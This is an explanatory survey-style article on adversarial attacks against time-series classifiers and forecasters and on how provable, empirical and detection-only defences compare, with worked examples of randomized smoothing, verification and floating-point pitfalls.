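# Provable, empirical and detection-only defences against adversarial attacks on time series: how to classify and compare them

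## Attacks on time-series models and three kinds of defence claim

A time series is a sequence of numbers ordered in time, such as an electrocardiogram, a share price or the readings of a motion sensor. Small changes to these numbers, chosen to mislead a particular machine-learning model, can often make the model give a wrong answer on a series that a person would still read correctly. Researchers call the change an adversarial perturbation and the altered series an adversarial example. Many defences now exist, and the claims made for them are of three kinds. Some defences come with a mathematical proof that no small perturbation can change the model's answer. Others are supported by tests in which most of the attacks tried failed. A third group is meant only to flag inputs that look manipulated.

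### What the models do

Time-series models mostly do one of three jobs. A classifier assigns a label to a series. For example, it can learn from the electrocardiograms of healthy people and heart patients and then label a new recording (Ismail Fawaz, 2020, *Deep Learning For Time Series Classification*). A forecaster takes the last L values (the look-back window) and predicts the next H values (the horizon). An anomaly detector scores a stretch of data and raises an alarm when the score exceeds a threshold.

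Time-series data usually arrive as a stream, which engineers cut into fixed-length windows and feed to the model one at a time. The running example here is a wearable activity classifier. Its sampling rate and window size come from a public dataset at the UCI Machine Learning Repository, for which volunteers wore a smartphone on the waist while they walked, climbed and descended stairs, sat, stood and lay down. The phone took 50 readings a second, and the dataset divides the recordings into windows of 128 readings, or 2.56 seconds, each overlapping the previous one by half. The recordings have three axes of acceleration and three of rotation, but the example uses a single channel, so each input is a list of 128 numbers. A new window starts every 64 readings, or 1.28 seconds, so a device that runs around the clock classifies 86,400 / 1.28 = 67,500 windows a day.

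### An early demonstration

In *Adversarial Attacks on Deep Neural Networks for Time Series Classification*, Ismail Fawaz, Forestier and colleagues (2019) applied adversarial examples to time series, about five years after they were first used against image classifiers. They knew of only one earlier attempt, against a nearest-neighbour classifier on a single simulated dataset. They attacked a residual network (ResNet), then among the most accurate deep networks for time-series classification, which they trained on each of the 85 datasets in the UCR archive, a standard collection of labelled series.

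They used two attacks. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) works out, for every sample in the series, whether raising or lowering it would increase the network's loss, the quantity that training tries to make small. It then moves every sample by the same amount ε in the harmful direction:

η = ε · sign(∇ₓ J(x, ŷ))

Here η is the perturbation, J is the loss and ŷ is the label the network gave the unaltered series. The basic iterative method (BIM) takes many smaller steps of the same kind and, after each one, clips every sample to within ε of its original value. Ismail Fawaz and colleagues set ε to 0.1.

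On average, FGSM cut the network's accuracy by 43.2% and BIM by 56.89%. The paper does not state whether these are percentage points or fractions of the original accuracy. When the network classified spectrographs of dry-cured hams as Spanish or French, BIM cut its accuracy from 80% to 21%. On spectrographs of Arabica and Robusta coffee beans, FGSM cut it from 100% to 50%, which matters commercially because a seller could profit by passing cheap Robusta off as Arabica. The altered series also reduced the accuracy of a fully convolutional network that had not been used to create them, by 38.2% for FGSM and 42.8% for BIM.

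Those networks are now old, but later work has not solved the problem. *Temporal Adversarial Attacks on Time Series and Reinforcement Learning Systems* (2026), a survey that has not been peer reviewed, cites a study of wearable activity recognition in which FGSM reduced one classifier's accuracy from 95.1% to 3.4%. The survey's second-hand figures deserve some caution, because it also lists InceptionTime among the networks that Ismail Fawaz and colleagues attacked in 2019, and their paper did not test it. The field remains small compared with image recognition, and *Adversarial Attacks on Online Handwriting using Salience-based Temporal Editing* (2026) still describes attacks on time series as an emerging area.

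### What the attacker may do

A result about an attack or a defence means little without a threat model, which specifies the attacker's goal and knowledge, what they may change, and what they can query. The most important part of the threat model is the perturbation set, which contains every altered version of an input that the attacker is allowed to produce. In the 2019 experiments, this set contained every series that stays within 0.1 of the original at each time step.

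Attackers differ in how much they know about the model. A white-box attacker has the whole model, including its parameters and gradients, and can run FGSM or BIM on it directly. A grey-box attacker has partial knowledge, such as the architecture but not the trained parameters. A black-box attacker can only submit inputs and observe outputs, which may include confidence scores or only labels, and may face a limit on the number of queries. An attacker without access to the gradients can also build the perturbation on a substitute model, and it may carry over to the target, as it did from the ResNet to the fully convolutional network.

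Attacks also differ in their goals. An untargeted attack on the activity classifier succeeds if "walking" is classified as anything else, while a targeted attack needs a specific wrong label, such as "sitting". For anomaly detectors, *Fortifying Time Series* (Liu, Alpcan and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes evasion attacks, which hide a real anomaly, from availability attacks, which set off a false alarm. Attacks on forecasters usually aim to maximise the forecast error.

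Many published threat models give the attacker more freedom than is realistic. *INTARG* (2026), a paper on attacks against streaming forecasters, argues that altering the entire input is often resource-intensive and unrealistic, so its attack changes only a few well-chosen time steps. *Temporally Unified Adversarial Perturbations for Time Series Forecasting* (Su, Bao and Zhang, 2026) points out that the usual attacks compute a new perturbation for each window, so the same moment gets different values in overlapping windows. This is impossible on a real stream, where a recorded value is fixed. In the running example, each reading except those at the very start and end belongs to two windows, so an attacker who alters it for one also alters it for the other. Attacks computed window by window can therefore overstate the danger. A guarantee that holds for each window separately still holds on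 a real stream, because it covers the consistent alterations as well as many combinations that could never occur.

An attacker also needs access to the readings. The 2026 survey found no peer-reviewed study that validated, on real hardware, an adversarial attack on wearable motion sensors. For the running example, it is safest to assume the attacker intercepts the readings between the sensor and the classifier, perhaps through altered firmware, and edits them digitally.

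### Measuring the size of an alteration

Most perturbation sets consist of everything within some distance of the original series. Write x for the original, x′ for the altered version and δ = x′ − x for the difference, sample by sample. Two distances dominate the literature:

- The L-infinity norm is the largest single change, max |δᵢ|.
- The L2 norm, or Euclidean distance, is √(Σ δᵢ²), which adds up the changes over the whole series.

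A limit on the change to each reading can't be compared directly with a limit on the total L2 change. If the attacker may move each of 128 readings by up to ε, the total L2 change can reach ε√128, or about 11.3ε. An attacker with an L2 limit of r can change one reading by r, or move every reading by less than a tenth of r. On a series of 24 samples, the same ε allows an L2 change of only 4.9ε, and Ismail Fawaz and colleagues found that short series resisted attacks better. Attacks on their shortest series, Italian electricity demand with 24 samples, had little effect when ε was below 0.3, which they attributed to the attacker having fewer points to alter.

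Both norms compare samples at the same position in each series, so a movement that starts a fraction of a second late can count as a large change. Dynamic time warping (DTW) allows for stretching in time before comparing the series. *Semi-Metrification of the Dynamic Time Warping Distance* (Jain, 2018) defines it through warping paths. A warping path between series x and z is a list of index pairs (i, j) that starts at (1, 1), ends at the last sample of both series, and at every step moves forward by one in x, in z or in both. Each path has a total, the sum of (xᵢ − zⱼ)² over its pairs, and the DTW distance is the square root of the smallest total.

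The series x = (0, 1, 1, 0) and z = (0, 0, 1, 0) differ only in the second sample, by 1, so their L2 and L-infinity distances are both 1. Their DTW distance is 0, because the path (1,1), (1,2), (2,3), (3,3), (4,4) pairs only equal values. Both series are stretched copies of (0, 1, 0), and Jain proves that stretched copies of one series always lie at DTW distance 0 from each other. Multiplying every value by ten increases the L2 distance to 10 but leaves the DTW distance at 0.

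DTW is therefore not a distance in the strict mathematical sense, since two different series can have a DTW distance of zero. Even a DTW set of radius 0 can thus contain series other than the original. At any larger radius r, every series within L2 distance r of x is also within DTW distance r. This is because the path that never stretches, (1,1), (2,2), (3,3) and so on, sums to exactly the squared L2 distance, and the smallest sum over all paths cannot be larger. Belkhouja, Yan and Doppa (2022) prove in *Dynamic Time Warping based Adversarial Framework for Time-Series Domain* that the DTW set is strictly larger than the L2 set. They also favour DTW because, they argue, a change that is small in L2 distance can turn a series into a real member of another class, in which case the model is right to change its answer.

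### Robustness as a statement about a whole set

With a perturbation set S(x) in hand, the property that defenders want is easy to write down. A model f is robust at the input x if

f(x′) = f(x) for every x′ in S(x).

The statement is hard to prove because it must hold for every x′ in the set. One adversarial example, an x′ that changes the output, refutes it, but failing to find one doesn't prove it because the set is far too large to search completely. Even if the attacker on the wearable could only raise each of the 128 readings by one fixed step, lower it by one step or leave it alone, there would be 3¹²⁸ possible windows, roughly 10⁶¹. A forecaster's output is a number that will nearly always shift a little, so the natural version of the statement is that the forecast error stays below a chosen limit for every x′ in the set.

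Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test inputs that a model classifies correctly. True robust accuracy is the share that it classifies correctly under every alteration in the perturbation set. It cannot exceed clean accuracy, because the attacker can leave the input unaltered, and for most models nobody knows its value. Experimenters can measure accuracy under attack, which is the share of test inputs still classified correctly after a named attack. This is never lower than true robust accuracy, but it may be higher, because a better attack might succeed where the named one failed. The 21% on the ham dataset therefore means that the network's true robust accuracy for that perturbation set could be anywhere from 0% to 21%.

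The same paper shows how far accuracy under attack can exceed true robust accuracy. On a dataset of engine noise, FGSM stopped fooling the network once ε became large, whereas BIM drove accuracy almost to zero. Every perturbation allowed at a smaller ε is also allowed at a larger one, so true robust accuracy cannot have recovered. FGSM searched the larger set poorly because it took one large step where many small ones were needed.

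### Three claims, and an older division

Defences differ in what their designers assert about the set S(x):

- A provable defence comes with a certificate, a proof for a given input that no alteration in the set changes the output.
- An empirical defence comes with a record of attacks that searched the set and mostly found no alteration that changes the output.
- A detection-only defence comes with an undertaking to flag altered inputs, and with no promise to classify them correctly.

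Proofs and failed attacks concern the same statement, but only a proof settles it for the input in question. However many attacks have failed, an adaptive attack, one designed with knowledge of the particular defence, may still refute it. A detection claim instead concerns how many manipulated windows the detector catches and how many of each day's 67,500 ordinary windows it wrongly flags. The 2026 survey similarly separates provable certification from what it calls implicit robustness, which includes adversarial training (training a model on adversarial examples), and treats detection under a separate heading.

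An older division sorts defences into proactive and reactive. Ismail Fawaz and colleagues took it from a survey by Yuan, He and colleagues (2017), *Adversarial Examples*. *Deep Learning Defenses Against Adversarial Examples for Dynamic Risk Assessment* (2020) defines reactive defences as those that detect adversarial examples after the network is built, and proactive defences as those that make the network more robust before an adversary generates any. The division helps an engineer decide where in a system to intervene, but it doesn't distinguish defences by the evidence for them. Adversarial training and training that permits a proof of robustness are both proactive, but only the proof rules out attacks that nobody has thought of yet.

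Some newer defences fit neither half. Liu and colleagues take an already trained anomaly detector, run it on many noisy copies of each window, and derive a certificate from the resulting scores. The certificate concerns whether an attacker can change the detector's decision. Their method is added after training, like a reactive defence, but it does not try to spot manipulated inputs. It is not a detection-only defence either, because the anomaly detector is itself the target of the attack and detects unusual events, such as a failing machine, rather than manipulated inputs.

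## What a provable guarantee asserts

A proof of robustness must cover every series in the perturbation set without testing each one. Formal verification does this by following the network's arithmetic from layer to layer. Randomized smoothing instead replaces the network with a vote over its predictions on noisy copies of the input, because the result of such a vote can change only at a limited rate as the input changes. Smoothing works with classifiers of any type and size, and its guarantee can be stated in one line.

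### Randomized smoothing step by step

Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, gave the method its standard form, improving on looser guarantees that two other groups had proved shortly before. It starts from an ordinary base classifier f, such as the activity network on the wearable. The smoothed classifier g returns the class that f is most likely to return when random noise ε is added to the window x:

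g(x) = the class c with the largest P(f(x + ε) = c), where ε ~ N(0, σ²I)

The notation on the right means that every reading gets its own independent draw from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation σ. Write pA for the probability of the most likely class and pB for that of the runner-up. The theorem is that g returns the same class for every altered window whose L2 distance from x is less than

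R = (σ/2) · (Φ⁻¹(pA) − Φ⁻¹(pB))

Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on the normal curve, so Φ⁻¹(0.5) is 0, Φ⁻¹(0.84) is about 1 and Φ⁻¹(0.977) is about 2. R is the certified radius.

An alteration δ shifts the whole cloud of noisy copies by δ. Suppose we know only that the base classifier f returns class A on a share pA of the original cloud. In the worst case, where the shift loses the most votes for class A, the decision boundary of f is a flat plane perpendicular to δ. The share for class A then falls to Φ(Φ⁻¹(pA) − ‖δ‖/σ), which stays above one half as long as ‖δ‖ is less than σΦ⁻¹(pA). This is the formula above with pB set to 1 − pA, and it holds for every other classifier with the same pA, since each keeps at least as large a share. Cohen and colleagues also prove that for any alteration larger than R, some base classifier with the same probabilities would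 change its answer, so pA and pB alone cannot guarantee a larger radius.

For a neural network, nobody can compute pA exactly. The certification procedure therefore estimates it by sampling:

1. Run f on a small number of noisy copies (100 in the original experiments) and take the most common class as the candidate.
2. Draw n fresh noisy copies and count the votes for the candidate. Reusing the first batch would bias the count upwards.
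3. From the count, compute a lower confidence bound on pA. The bound exceeds the true pA with probability at most α, the failure probability.
4. If the bound is above one half, report the candidate and the radius σΦ⁻¹(bound). Otherwise abstain.

The base classifier usually needs training on noisy data for this to work, because the noise is much larger than the alterations the guarantee covers. With σ = 0.5, the noise on a window of 128 readings has a typical L2 size of 0.5 × √128, or about 5.7.

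### How large the radius can be

If σ = 0.5, n = 1,000 and α = 0.001, suppose the classifier labels all 1,000 noisy copies of a window "walking". The probability of a unanimous vote is pA¹⁰⁰⁰, which is below 0.001 when pA is less than 0.001^(1/1000), or about 0.9931, so 0.9931 is the lower bound on pA. Φ⁻¹(0.9931) is about 2.46, and multiplying by σ gives a radius of about 1.23.

An attacker who changes all 128 readings by the same amount stays inside this radius only if each change is less than 1.23/√128, or about 0.11, while an attacker who changes a single reading can move it by almost 1.23. These limits are in the units of the input, so if the engineer has scaled the series to a standard deviation of 1, the first attacker can move each reading by only about a tenth of a standard deviation.

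No window can get a larger radius under these settings. Even if f returned "walking" for every conceivable input, so that the true radius was infinite, 1,000 samples would support a radius of only 1.23. More samples raise this ceiling slowly:

| Noisy copies, all agreeing | Lower bound on pA | Certified radius | Per reading, spread evenly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.9333 | 0.75 | 0.07 |
| 1,000 | 0.9931 | 1.23 | 0.11 |
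| 10,000 | 0.99931 | 1.60 | 0.14 |
| 100,000 | 0.999931 | 1.91 | 0.17 |

The computation required grows much faster than the radius. To certify every window as it arrives, the wearable would have to run its network about 780 times a second with 1,000 copies of each window, and about 78,000 times a second with 100,000. Cohen and colleagues used 100,000 copies, and certifying one image took them 15 seconds on CIFAR-10, a dataset of small images, and 110 seconds on ImageNet, a much larger dataset.

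Many windows will not produce a unanimous vote. If 950 of the 1,000 copies agree, the lower bound is about 0.925 and the radius about 0.72. If we knew that pA was exactly 0.95, the radius would be 0.82, which is the most that extra sampling could achieve. Only a better base classifier or a different σ could increase it further. Doubling σ doubles the radius for a given pA, but it also makes the noisy copies harder to classify, which lowers pA.

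In *Quadratic Advantage with Quantum Randomized Smoothing Applied to Time-Series Analysis*, Franco, Kempkes and colleagues (2024) use a quantum search algorithm to reduce the number of samples needed, which grows only as the square root of the classical number. They demonstrate this on time-series classification. Their method encodes each series as a string of bits, and the noise flips a limited number of them, so the certificates can't be compared with an L2 radius.

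### Which model, how often, and stable at what

The certificate applies to the smoothed classifier g, so it doesn't protect a device that runs f once on the raw window. A device that takes a vote only approximates g, because it uses a finite number of copies. Cohen and colleagues point out that an attacker can exploit this by moving the window, within the radius, to a point where the vote is almost evenly split. The true g still returns the right class there, but the device abstains because there are too few copies to establish which class is ahead. The guarantee therefore makes a changed answer very unlikely but does not prevent abstention. Even without an attacker, their ImageNet classifier abstained on 12% of images with 100 copies and on 1% with 10,000.

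Each certificate also has a failure probability α, which bounds the chance that its stated radius is too large. With α at 0.001 per window and 67,500 windows a day, up to about 67 wrong certificates are expected each day. An attacker would still have to find one of those windows and a suitable alteration, but certifying every window in a day does not guarantee that every stated radius is correct.

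Fischer, Baader and Vechev (2021), in *Scalable Certified Segmentation via Randomized Smoothing*, faced the same problem with images in which every pixel needs its own certificate. With N certificates, the chance that at least one is wrong can be as high as Nα, capped at 1. The simplest correction is to use α/N for each. To keep the chance of any error across a day of the wearable's windows at 0.001, each window needs a failure probability of about 1.5 × 10⁻⁸. With 1,000 unanimous copies, the ceiling on the radius then falls from 1.23 to 1.05, and restoring it would take about 2,600 copies. That is a modest increase for windows on which the network hardly ever errs, but where the vote is closer, the stricter test leads to more abstentions. Fischer and colleagues judged that the simple correction would take too much computation for whole images. Their own method lets the model abstain on unstable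 pixels and applies a multiple-testing correction to the rest.

The theorem does not depend on the true label. If the wearer is sitting and g returns "walking" with a radius of 1.23, the certificate is still valid, because no alteration smaller than that will change the wrong answer. A classifier that returns "walking" for every input is useless, even though no classifier is more robust.

A certified radius applies to a single prediction and is distinct from certified accuracy, which is measured for a model on a labelled test set. Certified accuracy at radius r is the share of test inputs that the model classifies correctly and certifies at radius r or more. On ImageNet, the best smoothed classifier of Cohen and colleagues at radius 0.5 had a certified accuracy of 49% and classified 67% of unaltered images correctly. At radius 3.0, the best one had a certified accuracy of 12% and classified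 44% of unaltered images correctly. Certified accuracy is zero beyond the sampling ceiling, however good the model is. An input without a certificate counts as a failure even if no attack on it exists, so certified accuracy is a lower bound on the true robust accuracy of g, apart from the small allowance for α.

### Smoothing on the UCR archive

In the main study of smoothing for time-series classification, *Boosting Certified Robustness for Time Series Classification with Efficient Self-Ensemble*, Dong, Li and colleagues (2024) found that plain smoothing performed only modestly on datasets where the networks were already fragile. A deep ensemble, which is a known improvement, averages the outputs of several networks with different random starting points before each vote. This steadies the outputs under noise, so the top class wins more of the votes and its probability, pA, rises. But it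 multiplies the training time by the number of networks.

Dong and colleagues' alternative trains one network on noisy series with random stretches set to zero. At certification time, five fixed masks, each keeping about 90% of the series, produce five versions of every noisy copy. The network's average output over the five versions decides that copy's vote. The masks are fixed because, Dong and colleagues argue, the guarantee requires the model to return the same output for the same input. However, the version that Cohen and colleagues proved also allows a random base classifier. Training took about a fifth as long as for an ensemble of five networks.

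They tested this on six UCR datasets and three architectures: InceptionTime (a convolutional network), LSTM-FCN (which includes a recurrent part) and MACNN (which uses attention). Each certificate used 1,000 noisy copies and a confidence setting of 0.001. These are some of the InceptionTime results, each giving the average certified radius and then the accuracy:

| Dataset and σ | One network | Five networks | Masks on scattered samples | Masks on continuous stretches |
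|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChlorineConcentration, 0.4 | 0.243; 59.5% | 0.361; 61.7% | 0.532; 58.5% | 0.540; 60.4% |
| ChlorineConcentration, 1.6 | 3.228; 54.8% | 3.654; 54.7% | 3.265; 54.9% | 3.752; 54.5% |
| CricketX, 0.4 | 0.814; 83.1% | 0.862; 84.6% | 0.862; 84.4% | 0.874; 81.5% |
| SyntheticControl, 0.4 | 0.902; 99.7% | 0.912; 99.7% | 0.808; 84.0% | 0.776; 91.0% |
| SyntheticControl, 1.6 | 1.182; 98.7% | 1.196; 98.3% | 1.469; 45.0% | 1.315; 65.7% |

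On ChlorineConcentration at σ = 0.4, masking more than doubled the average radius with almost no loss of accuracy. On SyntheticControl, it mostly did harm. At σ = 1.6, the scattered masks produced the largest average radius in the row but lost more than half of the accuracy, so a ranking by radius alone would put the worst classifier first. Dong and colleagues also report that masking works poorly with LSTM-FCN, which they attribute to recurrent models' sensitivity to missing values.

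The average radius seems to measure stability with no penalty for wrong predictions. At σ = 1.6, 1,000 copies of a window can give a radius of at most about 3.94. The last model misclassified 45.5% of the ChlorineConcentration series. If their radii had counted as zero, the average could not have exceeded 0.545 × 3.94, or about 2.15. The reported average is 3.752, so it must either include the radii of wrong predictions or leave those series out.

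The average radius that Dong and colleagues report on the CBF dataset at σ = 0.1 is 0.248, slightly larger than their stated settings allow. With 1,000 unanimous votes and a failure probability of 0.001, even the tight formula of Cohen and colleagues gives at most 0.246, and Dong and colleagues use one of the earlier, looser bounds, which should give somewhat smaller radii. The excess is tiny, but it suggests that their confidence interval was slightly less conservative than stated.

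They also attacked their models with projected gradient descent (PGD), an iterative attack much like BIM. On ChlorineConcentration, with σ = 0.4 and alterations of L2 size up to 0.25, the attack succeeded on 98% of series against an undefended network, 55% against a single smoothed network, 35% against the five-network ensemble and 24% against the scattered masks. At size 1.00, it succeeded on 84% against the scattered masks. On CricketX, which is harder to attack, the masks offered no clear benefit. At size 1.00, the attack succeeded on 33% or 39% of series against the masks, depending on their type, and on 32% against the single smoothed network.

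### Proofs about the network itself

A formal verifier takes a network, an input and a perturbation set, and tries to prove that the output keeps a stated property over the whole set, without adding random noise to the input or taking a vote over outputs. A verifier is sound if every property it reports as proved is true, and complete if it can prove every property that is true. An attack search that reports "robust" whenever it finds nothing is complete but not sound, because it can miss a perturbation that breaks the property.

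Exact verifiers turn the network into a system of constraints and pass it to a general-purpose solver, which either finds an adversarial example or proves that none exists. For networks built from the common ReLU unit, which replaces negative values with zero, this problem is NP-complete, so the running time can increase sharply as the network grows. In 2019, Cohen and colleagues knew of no exact method that had scaled beyond about 100,000 units. Later verifiers split the problem into many smaller ones, prove the easy ones with fast approximations and run much of the computation on graphics processors, but their running time can still increase sharply in the worst case.

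Approximate verifiers are sound and incomplete. They compute bounds that contain every value each layer can produce. In the simplest version, every quantity is an interval. If a reading lies between 0.9 and 1.1 and the network subtracts the reading from itself, the true result is always 0, but interval arithmetic treats the two copies as unrelated and gives a range from −0.2 to 0.2. This excess width builds up from layer to layer. The proof holds if the final range still satisfies the property. Otherwise the result is inconclusive, because the network may be vulnerable or the approximation may be too loose.

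*Robustness Verification of Deep Neural Networks using Star-Based Reachability Analysis* (Pal, Manzanas Lopez and Johnson, 2023) applies this approach to networks that estimate a number from a time series. It uses star sets instead of intervals. Each star set has a centre and several directions of movement, with linear constraints on how far one may go in each direction. A fully connected or convolutional layer, before its activation function, maps one star set exactly to another, which preserves the relations between readings. The analysis produces a range containing every output the network could give for the perturbed input.

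One of their networks estimates the charge of a lithium-ion battery from five measured features over 30 time steps. They counted a step as robust if the whole output range lay within 5% of the actual charge, and checked 100 consecutive steps. With noise on one feature, all 100 steps were robust, even when the noise was 10% of the feature's mean. With noise on all five features, every step was robust at 1% noise, but none were at 2.5%. The check took about 0.7 seconds on average when the noise affected one feature at one time step, and 21 seconds when it affected that feature throughout the window. The 21-second check is too slow for a device that produces a new window every 1.28 seconds.

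Unlike a smoothing certificate, the property Pal and colleagues check measures the permitted range from the true value, so a network passes only if it is both stable and accurate. On a second task, estimating the remaining life of a turbine engine, only 13% of steps passed at the lowest noise level. They acknowledge that this network tracked the actual remaining life poorly, so sensitivity to noise alone can't explain the low score.

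They also propose a softer score, the average share of the output range that falls within the permitted range. For the battery with 2.5% noise on all features, this score is 73.87%, even though no step passed. The score is useful for comparing designs, but it is not a guarantee, because an attacker can aim for the outputs that fall outside the permitted range.

### Bounds on forecasts and conformal prediction

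For a forecasting model, the guarantee must limit how far the output can move. According to Dong and colleagues, Yoon and colleagues extended randomized smoothing to forecasts of a single series in 2022, and Liu, Park and colleagues extended it to several series at once in 2023.

A more general theorem, which Cohen and colleagues mention in a footnote, shows how such a bound can work. If q(x) is the probability that a yes-or-no statement about the model's output is true when noise is added to x, then moving x by an L2 distance r changes Φ⁻¹(q) by at most r/σ. For example, if the statement "the forecast is below 52" is true for 84% of the noisy copies, Φ⁻¹(q) is about 1. An alteration of size σ can lower this to about 0 at most, so at least half of the forecasts stay below 52. If 84% of the noisy forecasts are also above 46, the same argument applies in the other direction, and the median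 of the noisy forecasts stays between 46 and 52 under every alteration up to size σ. In practice the percentages are estimated from samples, so they need confidence bounds, as pA does.

A guarantee that a forecast will stay within an interval is provable in the same sense as a classifier's certificate, because it covers every alteration in a stated set. The narrower the interval, the stronger the guarantee. A grid operator would find it useful to know that tomorrow's electricity demand forecast will stay within 1% of its unattacked value, but not that it could at most double, although both proofs may be equally sound. The interval also doesn't bound the demand that actually follows, because the median forecast may be stable and wrong.

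Conformal prediction surrounds a prediction with a set of values and guarantees that the set contains the truth at a chosen rate. The simplest version for a forecaster sets aside 999 past forecasts with known outcomes, sorts their absolute errors and takes the 900th smallest, q. Each new forecast then comes with an interval of plus or minus q. If the new case is exchangeable with the old ones, meaning that every ordering of the 1,000 cases is equally likely, then its error is equally likely to hold any rank from 1 to 1,000. The error therefore has at least a 90% chance of being among the 900 smallest, in which case the interval contains the truth.

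The theorem holds for any forecaster, however bad, because a bad one gets wide intervals. But its probability is an average over cases that arise by chance, and the standard version has no perturbation set. An attacker who picks the input to make the error large violates the assumption behind the proof. Time series can also violate it without an attacker, for example when demand drifts after the calibration period. The average can also hide poor coverage under some conditions. For example, coverage can be 90% overall but 98% on ordinary days and 50% during heatwaves.

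Franco and colleagues suggest that conformal prediction may be needed where models are too confident for smoothing-style certificates to be meaningful. Conformal prediction can add information about accuracy that those certificates lack, but it can't replace them against an attacker. A conformal set guarantees robustness only if a further proof shows that it is wide enough to account for every alteration in a stated perturbation set.

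### When the computer's arithmetic breaks the proof

All of these theorems concern real numbers. Computers mostly use floating-point numbers, which are rounded to a fixed number of digits, and the rounding errors can make a certificate false even when the theorem is correct.

Voráček and Hein (2022), in *Sound Randomized Smoothing in Floating-Point Arithmetic*, constructed a classifier that takes a single number x, subtracts 210/255 and adds it back. It returns class 1 if the result is exactly x, and otherwise class 0. In real arithmetic the result is always x. In floating-point arithmetic it is almost always x if x came from adding noise to 210/255, because the rounding has already happened, but only about 46% of the time if x came from adding noise to 0. With σ = 0.5 and 100,000 samples, smoothing certifies class 1 for every input within 1.26 of 210/255. This certificate is false, because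 the smoothed classifier gives class 0 to the input 0, which is about 0.82 away.

They extended the trick to images by building a classifier with a certified accuracy of 100% at radius 3 on 1,000 CIFAR-10 test images, although every one of those images has an adversarial example within distance 1. They worry that a dishonest vendor could use such a model to pass an inspection on a known test set. They also published a modified sampling procedure that is sound in floating-point arithmetic. It adds almost no overhead when the inputs take a limited set of values, as pixels do, and for the ordinary classifiers they tried it gave nearly the same certificates as the unsound method. Raw sensor readings also come from a converter with a limited number of levels, so the procedure should suit the wearable if the noise is added before any rescaling.

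Rounding can also break the guarantee for networks that nobody has tampered with. In *Getting a-Round Guarantees*, Jin, Ohrimenko and Rubinstein (2022) searched for adversarial examples just inside the certified radius, where rounding might have made the radius slightly too large. In theory, they should have found none. When they measured the alteration with ordinary floating-point software, they succeeded on more than 50% of inputs to random linear classifiers, and on up to 15% for a neural network that recognises handwritten digits. The rates were lower, but still above zero, under a stricter test that requires the true size of the alteration to be within the radius.

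Subtracting a small safety margin from every radius does not reliably correct for rounding error, because the size of the error depends on the model and the data. Jin and colleagues found errors ranging from 10⁻¹³ to 10³, and showed that an attack can succeed even after the radius is reduced by 0.1. They instead compute the radius as an interval, round its ends outwards at every step, and report the lower end.

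*No Soundness in the Real World* (Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity, 2025) shows that a verifier's guarantee may not hold for the deployed network even if the verifier rounds carefully. The order of additions can change the result. In double precision with rounding downwards, computing 2⁵³ + 1 − 2⁵³ from left to right gives 0, while 2⁵³ − 2⁵³ + 1 gives 1. Graphics processors often add numbers in an order that varies with the hardware or from run to run, so one set of weights can define several functions. Szász and colleagues gave networks hidden backdoors that react to the order or precision of the operations, and all the verifiers they tested certified properties that the deployed networks did not have.

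They offer no general repair and argue that verifying the deployed network is computationally much harder, but they mention fixed-point arithmetic, in which the rounding error has a known limit, as a promising alternative. *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (2026) addresses the problem for certificates based on a limit on how fast a network's output can change.

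How much rounding error matters depends on who built the model. For an engineer who certifies her own activity classifier, sampling error and the choice of perturbation set will usually matter far more. A regulator who receives a finished network from a vendor has more reason for concern, because the worst failures came from networks designed to produce them. The regulator would need to know what arithmetic and hardware were used to compute the certificate, and whether the device in the field uses the same.

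## Which alterations a guarantee covers

A proof of robustness for one perturbation set also covers every subset of it. But when two sets each contain perturbations that the other doesn't, neither proof implies the other, and comparing their radii doesn't show which model is safer.

The example window has 128 readings, all zero except for a spike of height 1 at reading 20. The table gives the size of four alterations to it under different measures. The Wasserstein distance, explained below, is the amount of signal moved multiplied by the number of steps it moves.

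| Alteration | L2 | DTW, any stretching | DTW, at most 4 steps | Wasserstein | Change in mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spike moves 1 step later | 1.41 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Spike moves 50 steps later | 1.41 | 0 | 1.41 | 50 | 0 |
| Every reading rises by 0.1 | 1.13 | 1.13 | 1.13 | not defined | 0.1 |
| Spike shrinks to half its height | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | not defined | 0.004 |

On the wearable, 1,000 noisy copies could support an L2 certificate of radius at most 1.23. A certificate of that radius covers a rise of 0.1 in every reading, but not a delay of the spike by one reading (0.02 seconds). A DTW certificate of radius 0.6 that allows up to four steps of stretching covers the delay but not the rise. A guarantee for every window whose mean changes by less than 0.05 would cover moving the spike anywhere in the window.

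A DTW set contains the L2 set of the same radius, so a DTW certificate of radius 0.6 implies an L2 certificate of radius 0.6, but not one of radius 1.23.

### Guarantees about summary statistics

In *Adversarial Framework with Certified Robustness for Time-Series Domain via Statistical Features*, Belkhouja and Doppa (2022) measure similarity by summary statistics instead of distances between readings. Their framework, TSA-STAT, treats an altered series as similar to the original if statistics such as the mean, standard deviation, skewness and kurtosis have each changed by no more than a set amount.

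As with DTW, their reason is that series close in L2 distance can belong to different classes. In the ChlorineConcentration dataset, some series from different classes lie within an L2 distance of 0.3, about the average size of the FGSM perturbations on that dataset. This also limits the radii that any correct L2 certificate can give. If a model correctly labels two series from different classes that lie 0.3 apart, their certified radii can add up to at most 0.3, because otherwise some series between them would need two labels.

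The TSA-STAT certificate comes from a theorem about noise. Take a series X with several channels, and add Gaussian noise with covariance matrix Σ in two ways: once with mean zero, and once with a mean μ that has one value per channel. Let p₁ and p₂ be the two largest class probabilities under the shifted noise, and let S be the sum of all the entries of Σ. The theorem states that the most likely class is the same under both kinds of noise if

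‖μ‖∞² ≤ max over a ≠ 1 of (2/(a·S)) · (−ln(1 − p₁ − p₂ + 2·[½(p₁^(1−a) + p₂^(1−a))]^(1/(1−a))))

The left side is the square of the largest shift in any channel, and a is the order of the Rényi divergence, which measures how far apart two probability distributions are. Running a classifier on two noisy inputs cannot increase the divergence between them. An earlier lemma shows that if the most likely class differs between the two inputs, the divergence must be at least the logarithmic term. A shift too small to produce that much divergence therefore cannot change the most likely class.

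Adding noise with mean μ is the same as adding μ to every reading in the channel and then adding noise with mean zero. The argument therefore concerns a constant offset, such as the error of a badly calibrated accelerometer. Belkhouja and Doppa make the much stronger claim that the classifier gives the same answer for any series whose channel means are within the bound δ of the original's. A useful classifier can't satisfy this. Suppose a walking window and a standing window have the same mean acceleration. If the walking window had any certificate of this kind, the classifier would have to label the standing window "walking" too. Adding the other statistics to the constraint doesn't solve this, because shuffling the readings into a random order leaves the mean, standard deviation, skewness and kurtosis unchanged.

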